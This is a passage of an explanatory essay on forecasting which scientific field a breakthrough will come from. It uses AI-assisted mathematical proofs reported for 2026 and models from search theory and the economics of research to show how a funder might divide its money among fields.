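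Fable 5.1 needed the least help, a median of 69.9 bits, and Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra needed only slightly more. Wen and colleagues prove that a model that needs *K* bits of help would produce the idea unaided with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ, which is about one in 10²¹ for 69.9 bits. This is only a lower limit, and it applies to one particular paper, so a model might have many good ideas without producing that one. Still, it suggests that even the best models are far from being able to predict a specific future paper.

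Language models may be improving quickly as forecasters of research. On an easier version of the test, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 needed a median of 53.4 bits, while its predecessor, GLM 5.2, needed 100.6. The two differ only in the later stages of their training.

Wen and colleagues also recorded what kind of help Opus 5 needed. For the papers it got right, it needed an average of 72.2 bits, including 43.7 to find key concepts and 11.6 to place the paper among 3,035 deep learning topics. The test's designers gave every option at each step the same probability instead of having the model forecast the topic, so placing the paper took about as many bits as it would for someone picking a topic blindly.

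With a small change, the same method could measure forecasts of which field a result will come from. Suppose the ministry has eight candidate departments. An adviser with no idea gives each of them one chance in eight and gets a penalty of 3 bits, whichever turns out to be right. The penalty is 1 bit for an adviser who gave the right department a 50 per cent chance, and 6.6 bits for one who gave it 1 per cent. Over enough past cases, the average penalty would show whether a model's advice was better than none. Someone would still have to decide which field the decisive idea came from in each case.

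### Choosing the next experiment

A language model could be good at choosing the next experiment without being able to foresee a distant result, because someone choosing experiments learns the outcome of each one and can change course. Suppose a result has eight possible explanations, all equally likely. A forecaster who has to name the right one in advance has a one in eight chance of being correct. An experimenter who knows no more than that can find it with three tests, if each test rules out half of the remaining explanations. Picking such tests takes skill, but it doesn't require predicting their outcomes.

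Someone has also usually chosen the problem and the field before the first experiment begins. Models that are good at this may lead to results sooner, as they did with the mathematical proofs of 2026, without being any better at predicting them. Once the ministry had chosen its ten groups, it could use such a model to help each group waste fewer experiments. Choosing the groups is more like the forecaster's problem, because the ministry may take ten years to find out that it funded the wrong department.

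## Expectations and outcomes in the mathematics of 2026

Mathematicians often state a problem exactly decades before anyone solves it, so forecasts about it avoid much of the vagueness that made the RAND and Kahn–Wiener predictions hard to score. Trefethen, in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, calls mathematics the only discipline that can pose a problem and settle it beyond doubt a century later. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was already 141 years old, and mathematicians had written a great deal about how a proof might go. It was proved in November 2026, so we can now compare the proof with what they expected.

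### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,627, which is 129 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error up to a number *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. At one million, the error could be at most about 550.

Bernhard Riemann put it in terms of the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which equals a product with one factor for each prime. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and looked for its zeros, the inputs that make it equal zero. Apart from some easily understood zeros at negative even numbers, he suggested that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, so that they all lie on a single vertical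 line. Trefethen notes that computers had found more than 12 trillion zeros, all of them on the line. Most mathematicians believed the hypothesis, but checking zeros one at a time cannot prove it, because there are infinitely many.

### Where mathematicians looked for a proof

Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement for "function fields", where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One can test this version by counting the solutions of an equation in a small number system, such as arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5. There, the equation *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 has eight solutions, although one would expect about five. The function-field version limits the difference between the actual and expected counts to 2√5, or about 4.5, and here it is 3. Helmut Hasse proved this for equations of this type in the 1930s, and André Weil extended it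 to all curves in the 1940s. Many number theorists hoped to adapt such a proof to the whole numbers.

Others hoped for help from quantum physics. In 1972 Hugh Montgomery told the physicist Freeman Dyson about a formula for how the zeros seemed to be spaced. Dyson recognised it from the theory of random matrices, grids of random numbers that physicists use to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Andrew Odlyzko later computed millions of zeros, and their spacing matched the formula closely. Energy levels are always real numbers, so if someone found a quantum system whose energy levels gave the heights of all the zeros, every zero would have to be on the line. Michael Berry and Jonathan Keating proposed a starting point for such a system in 1999.

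In the 1990s Alain Connes tried noncommutative geometry, which studies spaces where the order in which coordinates are multiplied can change the result. He showed that the Riemann hypothesis would follow if a certain formula held on one of these spaces. His approach overlapped with the others, since he was partly trying to imitate Weil's proof.

A funder who read all this might have divided the money among algebraic geometers, mathematical physicists and Connes's colleagues. Brian Conrey, who surveyed the subject in 2003, believed the problem was really about arithmetic and probably could not be solved with analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits and integrals.

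### When they expected one

Volunteers predict future events on the website Metaculus. In November 2025 the site's median date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, although only 21 people had made a forecast. Users put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem at 38 per cent (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). Their median date for a solution to one of the six remaining prize problems was September 2031.

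Experts were still cautious in the months before the proof. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but made progress on a related problem by raising the proportion of zeros known to be on the line from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was impressed but saw "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

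Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, was also doubtful. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said on a podcast in October that the Riemann hypothesis was still out of AI's reach and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. In March, according to Zador, Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas nobody had connected before.

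In 2026, Trefethen made the safer prediction that he would live to see at least one of three prize problems solved: the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP (whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve) and the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. He did not say which problem would be solved or give a date.

### The proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It states that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could be, but not that they all lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had long expected that even this would require new concepts. But number theorists who studied the proof found that it combined well-known ideas in a surprising way, according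 to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, which he had found with Claude in about six weeks. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov invented for function fields in 1969.

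Stepanov wanted to show that an equation like the one above cannot have too many solutions. He built a polynomial that was zero many times over at every solution. For example, (*x* − 3)² is zero at 3 "twice", because its slope is zero there too, and (*x* − 3)¹⁰ is zero there ten times. Mathematicians call this number the multiplicity. A polynomial of degree 1,200 can have at most 1,200 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it is zero ten times at each solution, there can be at most 120 solutions. It takes skill to get a high multiplicity without raising the degree too much.

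It is hard to see how this could work for the primes, because multiplicity depends on slopes and a whole number has no slope. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of replacing multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts".

A theta function is a sum such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, in which the powers are the square numbers. It has many hidden symmetries, so its value at one point fixes its values at many others. Functions with this much symmetry are called automorphic forms, and they contain a lot of information about whole numbers. A theta lift multiplies an automorphic form by a theta function with two sets of variables, then averages over one set. The result is an automorphic form with different symmetries, which keeps some of the original information and can itself be lifted. In the proof, each lift has roughly the same effect as one more unit of multiplicity, and the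 number of lifts grows like the square root of the range of primes. For primes up to one million, that would mean around 1,000 lifts.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the rest of the argument into three steps:

1. The chains of lifts, with other tools from number theory, give an upper limit for certain sums over primes.
2. Any zero to the right of the line would push these sums above the limit, so there are none.
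3. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side, so there are none to the left either.

Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran four kinds of check on the proof and found no errors. A team at Anthropic soon rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Understanding the proof is taking longer, and Alpöge himself has not yet mastered large parts of it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still leaves 13 statements to be proved later.

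### Which forecasts held

| | Before the proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Most mathematicians thought the hypothesis true | It is true |
| Timing | December 2059 (Metaculus median) | November 2026 |
| Route | New mathematics, or a new connection between areas (Tao) | Apparently a new connection between known ideas |
| Source | Function fields, quantum physics or noncommutative geometry | Number theory and arithmetic geometry, guided by function fields |

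The Metaculus median was 33 years too late. About half of all events should happen before a well-calibrated crowd's median date, so one early result doesn't prove that the crowd is badly calibrated. The site's forecast for the next prize problem is somewhat better evidence that it is. Users put the middle half of their probability between October 2028 and February 2036, leaving about a quarter for any earlier date. By the end of November 2026, mathematicians using AI had settled both the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem.

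Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and that one error made their dates for both problems too late. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage expects many results of similar importance if AI improves as much in the next year as it did in the last (Persiflage, 2026, *Initial Thoughts on RH*). A forecaster who dates the remaining problems by how long human mathematicians have failed to solve them may therefore repeat the mistake.

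Maynard's remark has held up better than it might seem, because he was talking about the methods Claude used in the summer, and the November proof derives from a different method.

Tao's forecast about the route is harder to score because he allowed for two possibilities. On the day of the announcement, he wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The Langlands program is a set of conjectured links between automorphic forms and equations in whole numbers. Zador says that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. The chain of theta lifts may count as the new connection Tao had in mind, but a prediction of only "a new connection" would have left a funder with many connections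 to try.

Forecasts of which field the proof would come from were the most accurate. Alpöge modeled his proof on the function-field proofs, as many number theorists had hoped someone would, and the difficult step is arithmetic, as Conrey had expected. Neither Tao nor Maier mentions random matrices or noncommutative geometry among the proof's ingredients. A funder would have missed the successful approach by backing only the physicists, but not by backing all three approaches.

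How impressive this is depends on how narrowly one defines the source. Anyone could have guessed that a theorem about primes would come from number theory. Predicting the use of theta lifts would have been a much better forecast, but it seems that nobody made it. The source also depends on how far back one looks, as it did for the weapons in Project Hindsight. Part of the theory behind theta lifts goes back to Irving Segal and David Shale's work on quantum fields in the 1960s, so physics could also receive a small share of the credit.

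For Navier–Stokes, the method of proof was easier to predict than the answer. The question was whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time, and Trefethen wrote that no one could predict the answer. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, proved that it can. Tao says they used one of the expected methods, which was to build an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies close to it.

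### A map of five proofs

Zador, a neuroscientist, tried to measure how many fields such proofs draw on. With Claude's help, he grouped about 30,000 highly cited mathematics papers into 35 fields, then compared five proofs that exist in Lean. AI produced the Riemann proof and an OpenAI proof about Navier–Stokes. People proved the other three, which were Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on waves, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture about sets of numbers with few different sums. He assigned each proof file to a field based on the names in the file.

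His first measure, "fields covered", is the effective number of fields in a proof. If a proof's steps are spread evenly over three fields, the effective number is 3. If 80 per cent of the steps are in one field and 10 per cent in each of the other two, one common formula gives about 1.5. The Riemann proof scored 12, the highest of the five.

He also counted links, where one step of a proof uses another. In the Riemann proof, 29 per cent of the links joined steps in different fields, again the highest share. But if the steps were spread evenly over 12 fields and linked at random, about 92 per cent of links would do so. Most steps therefore rely on others from their own field.

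Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software did all the sorting. The software sorted the files for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes more roughly than the rest. In another automatic map, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the classifier agreed with a language model about a file's field only about half the time, which gives some idea of how unreliable such sorting can be.

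The measures also count every step equally, so a long routine calculation counts for more than a short idea. The rewritten Riemann proof is less than a hundredth as long as the original and might produce a quite different map. Even if the figure of 12 is right, we can't tell whether the proof is broad because AI found it or because the problem is unusually hard. To separate these explanations, we would need human and AI proofs of the same theorem, or at least many more than five proofs.

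### The exponent of matrix multiplication

For matrix multiplication, many experts were wrong about the result itself. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example in graphics and AI training. The ordinary method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. One can cut larger matrices into four blocks each and reuse his trick to multiply the blocks, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight. This reduces the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

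By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had brought the exponent for matrix multiplication down to 2.376. The product of two *n* × *n* matrices has *n*² entries, so no method can have an exponent below 2, and many researchers expected the true value to be exactly 2. They had some reason to, since the exponent had fallen several times and nobody had proved that it must stop above 2. But it had fallen by less than 0.01 since 1990, which a forecaster could have taken as a warning.

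In October 2026, OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since proved it again. In November the company added an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Maier reports in a later article, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If we ignore constant factors, multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows takes a billion steps by the ordinary method and about 5.6 million with an exponent of 9/4, and would take one million with an exponent of 2.

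A wrong belief about the answer can affect what people work on. In 2005 Henry Cohn, Robert Kleinberg, Balázs Szegedy and Christopher Umans proposed two conjectures, either of which would have implied that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2. Since the exponent is not 2, both must be false, and anyone who spent years trying to prove one was attempting the impossible. A funder could have hedged by also paying people to look for a proof that the exponent is greater than 2.

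The method came from an AI company, whereas algebraists and computer scientists had made the earlier improvements. To learn which field its decisive idea came from, someone would still have to trace the ideas in the proof back to earlier work.

### One system that has read every field

Zador compares the Riemann proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue searched far more moves than a person could. A proof is a path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and Zador thinks only an AI trained on the literature of every field can search the whole tree.

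Tao said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March that AI systems "excel at breadth and humans excel at depth". The number of possible combinations helps explain why breadth might matter. Zador's 35 fields form 595 pairs and 6,545 groups of three. A mathematician who knows three fields well can explore three of the pairs and one of the groups. Research teams can cover more, but choosing the members well requires guessing which fields will matter. A system with knowledge of all 35 can start with the problem and try fields as it goes.

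But the search for the Riemann proof started from a human forecast of where the proof would come from. Alpöge chose the function-field analogy and guided Claude towards a setting where it might work. Persiflage can't tell how much of Alpöge's success was due to skill in using AI and how much to better models and more computing power, but suspects both contributed. Other mathematicians may therefore get worse results from the same models.

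The successes are also weak evidence of how often this kind of search works. During its attempt in the summer, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed. *Math 2.0* (Tao 2026), a set of slides from October, points out that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive computation.

Broad search would probably help most with published results that researchers have overlooked. For example, an AI that had read the early papers on RNA interference in petunias, bread mould and worms could have suggested that the effects had a common cause. Someone would still have had to inject double-stranded RNA into a worm to identify that cause.

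### Why mathematics may be a special case

Tao gives three reasons why AI has done so well in mathematics. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, a proof requires no experiments or outside data, and much of the earlier literature is available digitally. He says AI does far worse on tasks that are subjective, lack data or depend on the real world.

Checking matters because a search across fields produces mostly wrong ideas. Suppose an AI gave the health ministry 650 ideas for treating resistant infections, all of them wrong, as Claude's 650 were. If each idea took two months to test in mice and the ministry could run ten tests at once, testing them all would take almost 11 years. If the test wrongly approved 5 per cent of useless treatments, about 32 would seem to work. Lean checks proofs far faster, and a false proof has almost no chance of passing several independent checkers.

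Everything needed to prove a true mathematical statement may already be published, even if nobody has put it together, whereas a biologist may need a fact that nobody has observed. Nobody in 1928 could have learned from reading that the mould on Fleming's plate killed staphylococci. An AI might have led the inventors of PCR to the 1976 paper on Taq sooner, but only because someone had already collected bacteria from a hot spring.

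Some of the ministry's work is more like mathematics. A program that predicts protein shapes, for instance, can be tested quickly against known shapes, so an AI could try methods from physics, statistics and computer science without anyone first choosing among those fields. Growing bacteria and treating patients still require particular laboratories and skills. For that work, an AI could give the ministry a wider range of ideas, but the ministry would still have to decide which departments to pay to test them.

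## Dividing effort when the answer's field is unknown

A ministry that can't tell which department will find the treatment it needs can still work out how to divide its money among them. Mathematicians working for the US Navy studied a similar problem during the Second World War, that of searching for a ship lost in one of several stretches of sea.

### Searching the sea

Bernard Koopman and his colleagues belonged to a Navy group that worked out how to hunt submarines. They had established many of the basic ideas of search theory by the spring of 1942, according to *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986), which also lists later uses such as the search for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966.

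Imagine a search ship that can spot anything within a strip of a certain width. The area it covers is the width of the strip times the distance it sails. Let *c* be that area divided by the area of the whole region. If the ship never crossed its own path, its chance of finding the target would simply be *c*. But ships drift off course and cover some water twice, so Koopman assumed that the ship wanders at random. Divide its track into *N* short pieces. Each piece has a chance of *c*/*N* of finding the target, so the chance that they all miss is (1 − *c*/*N*)ᴺ, which gets very close to *e*⁻ᶜ when *N* is large. The chance of success is therefore

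1 − *e*⁻ᶜ

A ship that wanders at random finds the target 63 per cent of the time if it covers an area equal to the whole region, and 86 per cent of the time if it covers twice that area. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes the assumption of random wandering as conservative but realistic, because navigational errors make even a systematic search partly random.

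Researchers also search where others have already looked, so the tenth project in a field usually adds less than the first. To apply Koopman's formula to research, assume that the answer lies in exactly one field, that it lies in field *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and that effort *x* in the right field finds it with probability 1 − *e*⁻ˣ. One unit of effort is then the amount that gives a 63 per cent chance of success in the right field.

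### The best division

With effort *x* in a field whose probability is *q*, the chance of finding the answer there is *q*(1 − *e*⁻ˣ). A little more effort raises that chance at a rate of *q* × *e*⁻ˣ, which we can call the field's return. If one field had a higher return than another that was also getting money, the ministry could do better by moving some money to it. Under the best division, every funded field therefore has the same return, μ. Setting *q* × *e*⁻ˣ equal to μ gives *x* = ln(*q*/μ). Effort can't be negative, so the full rule is

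*x*ᵢ = max(0, ln(*q*ᵢ/μ))

with μ chosen so that the efforts add up to the budget.

Suppose the ministry gives microbiology a 50 per cent chance of holding the answer, chemistry 30 per cent and physics 20 per cent, and has three units of effort to spend. If all three fields get something, then

ln(0.5/μ) + ln(0.3/μ) + ln(0.2/μ) = 3

which makes μ about 0.114. Microbiology gets 1.48 units, chemistry 0.96 and physics 0.56. If the ministry's ten research groups supply 0.3 units each, this is about five groups in microbiology, three in chemistry and two in physics.

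The table compares this division with two simpler ones. The last column shows the results if the ministry has its probabilities backwards, and the true probability is 50 per cent for physics and 20 per cent for microbiology.

| Division | Chance of success if the beliefs are right | If they are backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Best division (1.48, 0.96, 0.56) | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Even split (1, 1, 1) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
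| Everything in microbiology (3, 0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Splitting effort evenly among the fields does almost as well as the best division, and it does equally well whichever field the answer comes from. Putting all the effort into one field does much worse, even when that field is the most likely one.

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) calls a figure like this 0.66 a subjective probability of detection, because it depends on the searcher's beliefs about where the target is. If the ministry's beliefs are either right or exactly backwards, they need to be right about 76 per cent of the time for the "best" division to beat the even split. Hardly anyone has tested forecasts of which field a result will come from, so the ministry has little reason to be that confident. It should allow for this doubt in its probabilities before using the formula.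 For example, if it thinks its ranking is as likely to be backwards as right, its probabilities become 35, 30 and 35 per cent, and the best division is nearly even.

The best split also depends on the size of the budget. The first bit of effort has a return of 0.5 in microbiology and 0.3 in chemistry. Microbiology's return falls to 0.3 only after the ministry has spent ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51 units, there. A ministry with less than that should spend it all on microbiology, and one with less than about 1.32 units should spend nothing on physics. A ministry that can fund only one group should therefore choose microbiologists, and one that can fund four should still leave out the physicists.

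With more money, the best division becomes more even. If the budget were ten units, microbiology would get 38 per cent, chemistry 33 per cent and physics 29 per cent. The ministry's division of the ten groups matches its probabilities (50, 30 and 20 per cent) only because the budget happens to be this size, so dividing money in proportion to the odds is not a good general rule.

Fields may differ in how quickly they can be searched, just as Koopman's stretches of sea could differ in size. If physicists could search their field four times as fast as microbiologists could search theirs, the first money should go to physics, because 0.2 × 4 is more than microbiology's 0.5. The answer may also lie in a field that isn't on the list, perhaps one that doesn't exist yet. If the ministry reserves 10 per cent for that possibility and reduces its other probabilities in proportion, the best division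 stays the same, but the chance of success falls from 0.66 to 0.59.

### When to concentrate

If every field could yield a treatment independently of the others, and the ministry knows how fast each one works, it should put all its money into the fastest field rather than spread it. The chance of success is 1 − *e*⁻ᴿ, where *R* is the effort in each field times that field's rate, added up over all the fields. Moving effort from a slower field to the fastest one always raises *R*. With rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per unit of effort and three units available, putting all three in the fastest field succeeds with probability 0.78, against 0.68 for the earlier "best" division and 0.63 for an even split.

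The numbers are the same as before, but a failure now means something different. If the answer lies in only one field, each failed project in microbiology makes it more likely that the answer is elsewhere, whereas if the ministry already knows the rate, a failure is just bad luck and the next project is as promising as the last. Spreading money across fields helps only if the ministry doesn't know where the answer is or if extra effort in a field has diminishing returns. The ministry is probably somewhere between the two cases, since more than one field might produce a treatment but nobody knows the rates.

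Koopman's curve also assumes that the first bit of effort in a field is the most productive. The assumption seems fairly realistic for many military searches but has definite drawbacks elsewhere, as de Guenin noted in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961). Some research achieves very little until there are enough people and equipment. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes such cases with an S-shaped curve. If a field needs *m* groups to reach its full potential, then *n* groups achieve this share of it:

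3(*n*/*m*)² − 2(*n*/*m*)³

If *m* is ten, five groups achieve half the field's potential, but two achieve only about a tenth. Dividing the ministry's ten groups into five, three and two succeeds with probability 0.34, while putting all ten in microbiology succeeds with probability 0.50. If *m* is five, the ministry does best to put five groups in microbiology, five in chemistry and none in physics, which succeeds with probability 0.80. *The simple economics of research portfolios* likewise concludes that society generally gains from pursuing several projects at once on a problem, unless the advantages of scale outweigh those of diversification.

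### Learning along the way

Suppose the ministry divides its three units in the best way at the start, spends them all, and finds nothing. The answer is now less likely than before to be in microbiology, where the search was most thorough. The new probability for each field is proportional to *q* × *e*⁻ˣ, the chance that the answer was there and the researchers missed it. The best division makes this chance equal for all three fields, so each now has a probability of one-third.

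If the ministry gets another three units, it should therefore give one to each field, for totals of 2.48, 1.96 and 1.56. It would have chosen the same totals if it had known from the start that it would have six units. *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020), a paper about the search for the missing airliner MH370, explains that Koopman proved this always happens in his model. So a searcher who gets no news except "not found yet" gains nothing by waiting to make a plan.

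Research usually provides more information than that. Early work may show that a method works better than expected or that it will be too expensive. Economists at RAND wanted to know when the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs and choose between them later. Nelson (1959) concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that parallel projects make most sense when the advance is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

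An invented example shows why the price of a prototype matters. Suppose that several approaches would all lead to a treatment, but that each has an equal chance of costing $200 million or $400 million to develop. The ministry can find out which by paying $10 million for a prototype. If it picks an approach blindly, it expects to spend $300 million. With two prototypes, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one approach will cost $200 million, so the expected total, including the prototypes, falls to $270 million. It falls to about $253 million with four prototypes and starts to rise again with a fifth. If prototypes cost $40 million each, though, building two raises the expected total to $330 million, which is worse than picking blindly. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, similarly found in a dartboard experiment that the best number of trials fell as the cost of each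 trial rose.

A ministry that isn't in a hurry can also try one approach at a time and stop when it finds something good enough. Weitzman (1979) solved a problem of this kind in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Pandora has several closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown value. She pays to open each box and may have to wait for the result, and at the end she keeps only the best prize she has found.

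Weitzman gives each box a "reservation price". Suppose Pandora can either take a guaranteed prize or open one particular box and keep the better of the two prizes. The box's reservation price is the value of the guaranteed prize at which she would be indifferent between these options. She should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once she has found a prize worth more than the reservation price of every box still closed.

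This can lead to surprising choices. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make a product:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing |
| Value if the company tries nothing else | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

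The company should try omega first, even though alpha looks far better because it is cheaper and faster and always saves something. If omega succeeds, alpha won't be needed, and if omega fails, the company can still try alpha. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average and starting with alpha 55.9. The difference is small, but it shows that the option worth more on its own isn't always the one to try first.

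When every box holds either the same prize or nothing, the rule simplifies to opening the box with the highest chance of success per dollar next. Weitzman notes that this is also a well-known rule for finding a lost object. Suppose a thorough search, certain to find the answer if it is there, would cost $100 million in microbiology, $50 million in chemistry and $20 million in physics. If the probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, physics has the highest chance per dollar and microbiology the lowest. Searching physics first, then chemistry and then microbiology costs $110 million on average. The opposite order, which starts with the most likely field, costs $129 million on average.

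Weitzman's rule doesn't allow for running several projects at once or abandoning one partway through. It also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but chemists may learn from one failed drug why similar drugs would fail. Weitzman thought it plausible that a box related to many others would be worth opening earlier, but he knew of no simple rule for such cases. Patients with resistant infections also can't wait while the ministry tries three fields in turn, which is a reason to fund parallel projects even when they cost more.

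### What scientists choose for themselves

Most scientists have some freedom to choose what to work on, but Kitcher doubted that they would divide their effort sensibly without a funder's direction if all they wanted was to be right. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models, much as people did with DNA. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so every chemist uses them. But the structure can only be found by building models, so the chemists haven't found it.

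In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so some chemists leave a crowded method for the other one. The selfish chemists may therefore do better as a community than the high-minded ones. Using the same curve as Koopman, Kitcher showed that prize-seekers divide themselves roughly in proportion to the methods' chances of success when extra workers quickly bring a method close to its full potential.

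We can apply his reasoning to the ministry's ten groups. If each group chooses its own field and wants only to win a prize, seven end up in microbiology, three in chemistry and none in physics. This division succeeds with probability 0.62, compared with 0.48 if all ten choose microbiology and 0.66 for the best division. The seventh group in microbiology stays there because it has a 6.3 per cent chance of the prize, and would have only a 5.2 per cent chance in physics. But it adds only 2.1 percentage points to the ministry's chance of a treatment, because most of its chance of winning is taken from the other six, whereas in physics it would add 5.2 points.

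In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) looked for a reward that would fix this. One possibility is to pay scientists according to how much each raises their project's chance of success. In the ministry's case this would produce the best division of five, three and two, but whoever set the pay would have to know those chances. Science mostly uses the priority rule, which gives all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens argues that this rule divides effort especially well when a second discovery of the same thing is of little use to society, as is usual in science.

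Kitcher and Strevens both assumed that scientists know how many others are working on each approach. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested this assumption with a simulation of 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a harder one. Both projects had the same maximum chance of success and the same reward, and each scientist was rewarded according to his or her contribution. Muldoon and Weisberg scattered the scientists over a square 35 units wide, where distance represented how hard it was to learn what someone else was doing. When the scientists could see everyone, they divided themselves well between the projects. When they could see only 12 units or less, most of them chose the easy project, and below seven units nobody worked on the hard one. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that funders could try publishing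 who is working on what, which would be cheap. The plant and worm researchers who came across RNA interference separately might have benefited from that.

Credit doesn't always go to the first discoverer. Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* argues that people credit whoever they first hear about, which favours well-connected scientists and can lead researchers to divide their effort less well. It gives the example of Grete Hermann, who found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics in 1935. Almost nobody noticed, and John Bell got the credit when he found the same flaw about three decades later. Similarly, a physicist unknown to microbiologists may have less reason to work on infections if she expects a microbiologist to get the credit.

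A funder may therefore need to support the less popular approaches deliberately. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, because physicists seemed to have shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on the theory, which turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if the evidence of the time was against them. He also points out that one person who leaves a popular approach may achieve nothing where research needs a critical mass. A laboratory director who can move a whole team is more likely to make a neglected approach work.

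### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the human genome

People who want governments to concentrate research on one goal often point to three American projects that cost billions of dollars and succeeded: the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the sequencing of the human genome. To judge whether the health ministry should imitate them, we need to know how much scientists already knew when each project began.

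When the US Army took over work on the atomic bomb in 1942, there was little doubt that the decisive science would come from nuclear physics and chemistry. Hahn and Strassmann had found the evidence that uranium atoms split more than three years earlier. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. Their estimate was too low, but it made a bomb seem practical. In 1941 chemists in California showed that plutonium splits too.

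Nobody knew the best way to make enough uranium-235 or plutonium, however, so in May 1942 the project's scientific leaders recommended working on five methods at once, three for separating uranium and two for making plutonium. Engineers soon dropped the uranium method that used centrifuges and later added another. The scientists at Los Alamos also worked on two ways of setting off the bomb. In 1944 they discovered that the simpler one wouldn't work with plutonium, and they could switch most of their effort to the other because a small team had already been studying it. The leaders paid for so many parallel efforts mainly because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first.

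Apollo needed even less new science. When President John F. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, the Soviet Union had already hit the Moon with a probe and put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. Engineers could calculate the path to the Moon with Newton's laws, and they were already developing the giant engine for the rocket's first stage. They still had to choose how to make the trip. A single huge rocket could fly straight to the surface, astronauts could assemble a spacecraft in Earth orbit, or a small lander could separate from its mother ship in lunar orbit. NASA compared the three options mostly on paper and chose the lander in 1962, although nobody had yet joined two spacecraft in space.

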